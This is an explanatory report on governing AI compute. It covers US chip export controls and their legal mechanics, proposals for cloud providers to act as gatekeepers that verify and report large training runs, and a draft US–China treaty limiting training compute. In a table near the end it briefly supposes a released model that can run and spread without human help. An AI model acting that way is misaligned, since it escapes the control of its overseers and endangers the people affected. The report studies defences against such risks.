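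BIS restricted chip exports to all of China, rather than only to its armed forces, because, it said, China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in military use. Civilian companies therefore bear much of the burden. A military laboratory that needs only a few hundred chips may well get them anyway. The controls limit how many chips China can get, so they should matter most for uses that need a great many, such as training the largest models or running thousands of copies of them.

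Few advocates promise a permanent lead. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* describes the controls as a way to prolong a US advantage during a critical period. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* is more cautious, concluding that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts, and only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and the foundry SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. It calls both tasks exceedingly difficult. The case for the controls therefore depends on a few years' delay coming at the right time and on the United States using it well.

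### Weaponised interdependence

Many people now explain this kind of power with a theory that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). They observe that global markets tend to produce hubs. A bank wants to use the payment-messaging service that other banks already use, and a company that handles the most business learns the most from it. Hubs can form without any political plan, but once one exists, its customers find it hard to leave, and a state with authority over it can use it against them.

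Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a hub. The *chokepoint effect* is the state's ability to limit others' use of the hub or penalise them for using it. The *panopticon effect* is its ability to collect information that passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. For either effect, the state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can make the hub's owners cooperate.

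Farrell and Newman tested the theory on financial messages and the internet. In finance, the United States and its allies together could read information from SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international transfers, and cut countries off from it. On the internet, the United States could obtain information without its allies' help because so much traffic passed through American companies, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to cut off another country. Farrell and Newman did not study chips in detail, and mentioned supply chains only to say that anecdotal evidence there was consistent with the theory.

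Chips fit Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence quite well. TSMC became a hub largely through the learning effect they describe, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the kind of domestic institution that was missing for the internet. Legal authority is the harder condition to meet, because TSMC and ASML are foreign companies and the United States has had to stretch its law to cover them.

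Refusing a licence to sell chips to China uses the chokepoint effect. A chip registry, or a duty on cloud companies to report large computing jobs, would use the panopticon effect. A licence with conditions uses both, since the buyer must hand over information to keep its supply. The two effects can also conflict. A Chinese developer that trains on Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre leaves no records with Nvidia, TSMC or an American cloud company. Denying chips therefore has a drawback for anyone whose main concern is safety, because the developers it drives out of the American supply chain become harder to watch.

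### The legal machinery

An export control usually requires the seller to get a licence before sending a listed product to a listed place. How officials treat the application matters most in practice. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse unless the applicant shows a good reason for an exception, while under *case-by-case review* they have no default answer.

BIS decides which AI chips to control mainly by their *total processing performance* (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 16,000 at 16-bit precision, well above the main control threshold, which has been 4,800 since October 2023.

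Other restrictions apply to specific customers. The Entity List names organisations that officials have reasonable cause to believe are involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to send these organisations goods that they could otherwise ship without one. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It adds names by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove them.

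Neither restriction would achieve much if it covered only goods shipped from the United States, because TSMC makes the leading AI chips in Taiwan. The *foreign direct product rule* closes this gap by extending US export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS developed a version of the rule to target Huawei and in 2022 applied the same approach to other listed Chinese organisations, as Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* explains. That year BIS also wrote versions for Russia and Belarus, and one for advanced computing that applies to a whole class of chips, whether or not the buyer is on a list.

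### How US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia's H200 chip uses the same processor as the H100 but has more memory. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, and Nvidia could have the finished chip shipped to a customer in Shanghai without it entering the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, dated November 2024, applies American law to a foreign-made chip that has either of two connections to the United States. The first is that the chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software, as the H200 is, because Nvidia designed it in California. The second is that the chip comes from a factory in which a "major component" is the direct product of such technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. TSMC's factories use many American tools, so the second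 connection would cover even a chip designed entirely in China. The chip must also be powerful enough to appear on the control list, and the H200 easily qualifies with a TPP of about 16,000.

The destination also matters. The rule covers a shipment if the seller knows the chip is going to China or certain other countries, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. It would cover an H200 for a data centre in Malaysia with a Chinese parent company, but not one for a German company's data centre in Germany.

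If Nvidia wanted to send the H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS would presume denial, because its more lenient January 2026 policy applies only to exports from the United States. To use that policy, Nvidia would have to bring the chips to America, have an independent American laboratory test a sample from the batch, and then export them to China. The Malaysian data centre could not use this route, because BIS still presumes denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China.

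Export controls depend heavily on sellers knowing who will receive their chips. TSMC made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, although Huawei was on the US Entity List. The restrictions applied to TSMC in Taiwan, but the orders came through another Chinese company, and TSMC lacked the information it needed to apply them. RAND blames TSMC for not doing basic due diligence, and estimates that the dies gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s.

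### From one threshold to a worldwide system, 2022–2025

The first in the sequence of US rules on AI chips came on 7 October 2022, when BIS required a licence to send China any AI chip at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, which had come out in 2020. For most applicants, the default was denial. BIS also created the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule. Among several restrictions on chipmaking, it required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS acted without US allies, but said it would replace its own controls on AI chips if they agreed on common ones.

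Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections between chips, which put them just under the limits. In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a test and based the thresholds on processing performance. It also introduced the headquarters test, so that a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rules by buying through a foreign subsidiary. These changes took effect in November. Nvidia then designed the H20, which it could sell to China under the new limits. The H20 had much less processing power but plenty of memory bandwidth. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and wrote further foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment.

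In its last week in office, the Biden administration went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips sold anywhere in the world. Eighteen allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the restrictions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. About 120 other countries faced caps on chip imports, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could get none.

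The rule combined the chokepoint and panopticon effects. A data-centre operator could apply to become a "validated end user", which did not need a licence for every shipment, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes. In return, it had to accept security and reporting conditions. BIS also placed its first controls on the parameters of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the parameters. Without this control, a company that could not export the chips might have exported the finished model instead.

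Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS also promised a formal notice withdrawing the rule. A year later, it still had not withdrawn the rule or enforced it.

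### The H200 decision

The Trump administration was less consistent about sales to China. It paused exports of the H20 in April 2025, then reversed the decision after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president directly, as City Journal reported. The Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the chip anyway. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips, but it seems to count against the claim that China is desperate for American hardware.

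On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, to China. One reason was the fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor and that the controls were therefore reducing Nvidia's sales without holding China back. Another was a preference for a ceiling that rises as American chips improve, instead of a fixed one. The administration reportedly planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

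A limit based on the age of American chips does not account for what China can make. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip at the time, and 50% more memory bandwidth. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally, each could build a data centre larger than any then operating.

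The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, but the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation proposed for China, does not. City Journal puts its performance at twelve times the H20's, or about twice the H200's, which implies a TPP of around 30,000.

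A chip that meets the limits still has to satisfy several conditions:

- It must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity needed for American customers.
- Total shipments of that product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must check who its own customers are and prevent unauthorised remote access.
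- The applicant must list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or owned by companies there.

The 50% cap makes McGuire's scenario of three million chips unlikely. By McGuire's figures, Nvidia made about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, roughly double its 2024 output, and a fifth of the 2025 chips were from the H200's generation. Even if that fifth and all the 2024 chips had been H200s sold for use in the United States, the cap would have allowed China about 1.6 million. Further American sales would raise the limit, but American buyers have mostly switched to newer chips.

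BIS's stated aim also changed. In 2022 it was to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips. In January 2026 BIS wrote that the new conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which is a much easier standard to meet. The rule also relies more on the panopticon effect than earlier rules did, since buyers that BIS once refused can now get chips by providing information about their users. But the chips would be in China, where American officials have little power to check that information.

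### Guidance in 2026 and the AI Overwatch Act

The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule seems to have led some companies to assume that they could sell freely to Chinese-owned data centres outside China. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that they could not, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains. The headquarters test from 2023 was still in force, so selling to a company in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates with a Chinese parent still required a licence. BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, and pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations. On 16 November it issued a rule that requires licences for exports to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and limits what Chinese customers can rent remotely.

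BIS made all these changes by regulation, so this administration or the next can reverse them the same way. The AI Overwatch Act would put part of the policy into statute. The bill, led by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips of Blackwell's calibre to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes denial for such chips, so in practice the bill would prevent the president from approving them as he approved the H200. The bill would apparently still allow case-by-case approval of the H200, because the ban is set at Blackwell's level.

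A year earlier, Congress had considered a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers the first chance to purchase advanced chips. Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to remove it from the annual defence bill. This time, Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of that bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. That day, his committee publicly questioned Huang about Nvidia chips diverted to China.

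By 9 December the House's final text of the defence bill included the Act, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The package was not yet law, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass it within days.

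## The case for using cloud providers as gatekeepers

An export licence controls a chip only up to the day it ships. After that, the owner of the data centre decides who uses it and can change customers at any time. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent one in Malaysia. An American company that wants to train a dangerous model never needs an export licence. A cloud provider could help with both problems because it deals with its customers continuously and can cut them off.

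### Why enlist a third party

The idea of a gatekeeper comes from legal theory. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but might have prevented. The examples include lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. In Kraakman's sense, a gatekeeper can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, whereas a whistleblower can only report it to the authorities. A company needs an auditor's signature to sell shares to the public, so an auditor who won't sign can stop a fraudulent sale.

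Enlisting a gatekeeper makes sense when it can detect and stop misconduct more cheaply than the state can. Kraakman set four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and ordinary penalties do not deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can prevent it reliably, even if wrongdoers look for someone more obliging.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

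Cloud providers meet most of these conditions. A fine is little use once someone has stolen a model or used it to design a pathogen. The provider has little financial reason to check whether a developer has told the government about a training run, because it gets paid either way. It also already measures each customer's use for billing. Providers may not meet the third condition, because a customer that one provider refuses can try another or buy its own chips.

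Regulators already use private companies as gatekeepers in other industries. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes firms that must include a right of inspection in their contracts with other businesses and punish the violations they find. Van Loo thinks this gives understaffed regulators a promising tool, but warns that a badly designed duty creates "unaccountable authority".

### Four roles for a cloud provider

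*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as gatekeepers for AI. The paper notes that airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to board some people, and that banks have similar duties to prevent money laundering. Few companies can host the largest AI projects, so a regulator would have few gatekeepers to supervise. The providers' duties would cover only customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more, enough to build or run the most advanced general-purpose models.

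Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As a securer, the provider makes models harder to steal by guarding the building, updating the hardware's built-in software and isolating customers from one another. If the provider and customer are both careful, they can probably keep out opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. The researchers therefore suggest stricter security standards for any site that can train a frontier model.

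As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who used how much computing and when, but does not have to analyse it. Investigators could use the records after an accident to find out who built the system responsible, and officials could use anonymised totals to see how compute is spread across the economy. Most of the information would stay with the provider unless a warrant, a violation or a very large training run triggered a report.

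A cloud provider acting as a verifier checks what customers claim. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, and a customer says it is using its chips to train several smaller models. The provider would compare this claim with the customer's actual usage and report any mismatch to the regulator. For less risky work, spot checks might be enough, much as tax authorities audit only some returns.

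As an enforcer, the provider withholds computing. It could refuse to start a large job until the developer proves that it has notified the government, slow down a suspicious job during an investigation, or close the account. Export controls are much blunter because a government can't easily recall a chip that has gone abroad, while a provider can suspend a customer and restore service once the problem is fixed. Heim and colleagues present this as a conceptual model and say that parts of it need more research before it could become law.

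### What a provider can see

Cloud companies generally design their systems so that they can't inspect customers' code or data. They still collect a good deal of other information, which Heim and colleagues sort by how useful it is and how easily a customer could disguise it:

| Information | What it helps to establish | Do providers collect it? | Can customers disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it |
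| Chips rented and hours used | Amount and likely type of computing | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Amount and type of computing | Yes | Partly, by slowing the work |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Amount and type of computing | Some do | Partly, by slowing the work |
| Code, data and training settings | Exactly what the customer is doing | No | Not applicable |

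Billing records are the most reliable of these, because nobody can rent chips without the provider knowing how many. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the rental time gives an upper limit on the size of any job. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider therefore knows from billing records alone that this customer did not complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on its chips. Heim and colleagues call this estimate *compute accounting*.

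The developer could still have done the rest of the work elsewhere. If it split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP evenly among five providers, each would see only a fifth of it. Bank customers use the same tactic, called "structuring", when they break up a payment to stay below the amount a bank must report. To detect a split run, a regulator would need records from all the providers in a common format.

When a customer has enough chips to exceed a threshold, the provider needs to know whether the customer is training a model or running finished ones. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to be recognisable because tens of thousands of chips would stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular ways, with little traffic to or from the internet. Six commercial providers told the researchers that they already often collected such measurements to improve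 their services.

Researchers have had some success classifying jobs from this kind of data. One team used records of more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Others reached similar accuracy on other kinds of large computing jobs, in some cases using only the machines' power draw. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and had no reason to disguise them.

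Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that the law requires developers to report, and its classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs, so around five out of six flags will be false. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, using the classifier to check the declarations, and having staff follow up on doubtful cases.

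The 2024 pattern also describes *pre-training*, in which a model learns from a fixed body of data. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and learns from the better attempts. During these attempts, the chips do much the same work as when they serve users, so a provider may find this kind of training harder to recognise.

No matter how good its classifier is, a provider can't tell whether the training data included virus genomes, whether the developer ran a safety test, or which model a customer is offering to the public. *Confidential computing* might eventually help. A protected area of the chip would process the customer's code and data and produce a proof of one agreed fact, without revealing the rest to the provider. Heim and colleagues say this would take further technical work.

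### From customer checks to export law

The simplest duty for a provider is to establish who a customer is before serving it, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. In 2023 Microsoft and the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such checks for anyone seeking enough chips to train a frontier model. Banks investigate their riskiest clients more thoroughly and sometimes commission intelligence reports to find out who ultimately controls them. Cloud companies could afford to do the same for a few very large customers, some of which may be hiding behind shell companies.

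In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The reporting duty would have required providers to tell the government about a training run but not to stop it, which is closer to whistleblowing than gatekeeping.

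American developers, by contrast, had to report their own largest training runs under the order, and no cloud company had to confirm those reports. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the providers' duties to domestic customers so that the government could check the developers' reports against the providers'. The US government has since focused instead on Chinese customers, using export law.

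US export law had a large gap for cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to its rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Letting someone in Shanghai log in to a server in Singapore therefore did not count as an export, although sending the server to Shanghai did.

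Congress has tried to change this more than once. Representative Mike Lawler's first bill passed the House in 2024 but never received a Senate vote (Caixin Global, *US House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). His Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled goods and penalise violations (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). BIS could use this power only where the remote use might pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). By mid-November the Senate had not passed the bill.

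A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would do little about Kraakman's second condition, because a provider would still have a financial reason not to report a customer that pays well.

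BIS's "validated end user" scheme already came close to the securer and record-keeper roles that Heim and colleagues describe. Besides meeting the scheme's security and reporting conditions, data-centre operators had to pass a review by four government departments and might have to accept on-site inspections, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. But operators could choose whether to apply.

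### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which applies before the public has had a chance to comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen with a BIS rule, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

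BIS still does not treat renting out computing power as an export, but it does restrict the use of chips to provide it. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case. In US export law, "knowing" includes deliberately ignoring the signs, so a chip seller has to ask about a data centre's customers, and the data centre has to ask who owns those customers.

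"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power that BIS uses. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would fill 95 standard servers and draw about one megawatt in total. At 40% of their top speed, these chips could perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them more than ten years. A chip with twice the H100's TPP would reach the threshold at about 380. The threshold is therefore far below the size of a frontier training project. It is also well below the roughly ten megawatts at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre, so BIS depends heavily on what operators know and disclose.

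Operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Two such sites that each rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company would have a combined TPP of 15.8 million and need a licence. BIS apparently doesn't add unlinked sites together, so the company might still rent 700 chips from each of several operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but could run many copies of a trained one.

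The BIS rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for German customers and later rents them to a Chinese one, it needs a licence once the service to the Chinese customer passes the threshold. A data centre that already passed the threshold before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". BIS may have little direct power over a Malaysian company, but the company will probably want to buy more American chips.

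A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers chips more likely than normal to be diverted from these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if exporters file reports, which Stan says are monthly.

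Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. This was legal before 19 November. Now the data centre must get a licence by February to continue the rental, because the chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 million. If it cut the rental to 700 chips and had no other such customers, it would fall below the threshold, but anyone shipping it more H100s would still need a separate licence because the site is in Malaysia. An American cloud company in Malaysia could receive new chips without the shipping licence, but it would still need the rental licence to serve the same customer on the same scale.

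The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts on social media. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the customer is computing, which a provider can't readily see. A Chinese retailer could rent several thousand chips for recommendations and then train a language model on some of them. The provider would have to rely on the customer's word, patterns of use or a right to inspect the work.

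BIS used the same rule to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting the parameters of advanced models. It also gave chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from a designer in a restricted country falls outside the controls. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, so operators may face questions about past business.

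The November rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips located in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items there, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

Even with that power, BIS would enforce a policy of denial. Under the November rule, a provider has to find out where its customer's parent company is located and how much computing the customer uses, but not whether the customer's model is safe. A government could ask providers to collect safety information too, but the United States has not done so.

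### When the provider is not independent

A gatekeeper is supposed to be a third party, but several of the largest AI developers own their data centres. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for a little over half of the compute that Epoch AI attributed to the five leading developers in December 2025. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use, so that it could not escape them by claiming to have no customers. That would close the legal gap, but the company would be checking itself. The regulator would need its own auditors or inspectors, and would lose much of the saving that made gatekeepers attractive.

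OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, some of it from their own investors. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that reported such a customer could lose rental income and damage its own investment. Arthur Andersen faced a similar conflict as Enron's auditor, because it also earned large consulting fees from the company, whose accounts it approved before the collapse in 2001. Governments can penalise providers that fail to check, and billing records would be hard to falsify without also falsifying the provider's reported revenue. These safeguards work better for ensuring that providers count chips accurately than for ensuring that they judge suspicious jobs fairly.

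Providers also compete with their customers. Google sells its own Gemini models while renting chips to Anthropic, and detailed measurements of how those chips behave might reveal something about Anthropic's methods. Heim and colleagues would limit routine checks to non-confidential information that providers mostly already have, though they concede that some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data. They expect little effect on competition because the duties would apply to so few companies, but those are the customers whose models compete most directly with the providers' own.

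Customers could also move their work to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it. The November rule is less vulnerable to this because it applies to American-controlled chips wherever they are, so a Chinese company gains nothing by moving its work from a data centre in Singapore to one in Germany. The company could still use a provider in China that runs Huawei chips. A safety duty that applied only to cloud companies in the United States would be easier to avoid, since any customer could rent the same Nvidia chips abroad.

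Foreign customers may not want a provider that reports to Washington, and Heim and colleagues warn that American cloud companies could lose business as a result, including contracts with foreign governments. They hope that shared international standards and strong privacy protections would win other countries over. BIS has chosen pressure instead, saying it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond by restricting their imports, requiring licences for more chip sales or lowering their status under US export law.

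## The case for hardware control as the basis of an international agreement

If the United States or China agreed to limit its AI development, it would want to check for itself that the other had done the same. Reports from American cloud companies to Washington don't reassure the Chinese government about what American laboratories are training. Advocates of a hardware-based agreement argue that chips are the only ingredient of AI that rivals could count well enough to trust such a limit. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't confirm that a foreign laboratory has stopped using an algorithm.

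Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) with current methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a halt would have to include both countries.

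### The draft treaty

The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council, and a technical body under it would coordinate inspections. The treaty's core is a set of limits on training:

| Compute used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and the developer may use only listed methods |
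| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |

The ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute in the earlier example, and would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and partly because better methods will get more out of the same compute by the time a treaty takes effect. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

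Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and each country would update it every 90 days. The size limit fits the training limits because 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, where the prohibition begins.

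Registered clusters would then have to be in monitored data centres. Large sites could stay where they are, under private ownership, while the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay registered until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Inspectors would also check that the chips did only permitted work, such as running existing models. If inspectors couldn't tell whether this was so, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

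Under the treaty, inspectors would track new AI chips from the foundry and the memory plant through packaging to a registered data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, while sales to non-members would be refused by default. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent even between members, because a country could build a factory, leave the treaty and go on producing chips for years. Taiwan's unusual diplomatic status need not be an obstacle, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States. Under the proposal, a similar arrangement could cover chips.

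The treaty would also restrict research, because a limit on compute fails if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Countries would control or ban work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which seems few enough to keep track of. But they concede that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers could escape notice, which is a serious weakness because the treaty's main attraction is that inspectors can count chips.

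Members would first respond to violations with sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that had never signed the agreement. The paper judges that the plan would work technically if governments adopted it in late 2025, but acknowledges that the political will did not exist. It therefore also describes a staged version that begins with sharing information.

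### How much a country could hide

Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 H100s to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their 16-chip limit is therefore far below the size they are confident inspectors could detect.

On the paper's assumptions about speed, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. It would draw around 1.3 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect a data centre. But it would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of recent leading models. A country could therefore break the limit fairly easily but would still have trouble secretly training a model of that size. The gap between the limit and that scale is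 the treaty's main safety margin, and it would shrink if the research restrictions failed.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they wanted to. Barnett helped write the draft treaty and uses it as the model of what they would need to do. He identifies 15 pathways in four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

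| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Training limits | | Developers learn to train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms improve; new kinds of AI need less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops such a model, releases it, or releases one that can run and spread without human help |
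| Politics | AI companies block restraint; states refuse inspection; states won't enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | |

Three of the four reversible problems are political, which makes sense because governments and voters can change their minds but can't undo the discovery of a better algorithm. These are Barnett's own judgements, though, and they don't cover how long a reversal would take. If states refused inspections for ten years and then allowed them, several of the irreversible changes might have happened by then.

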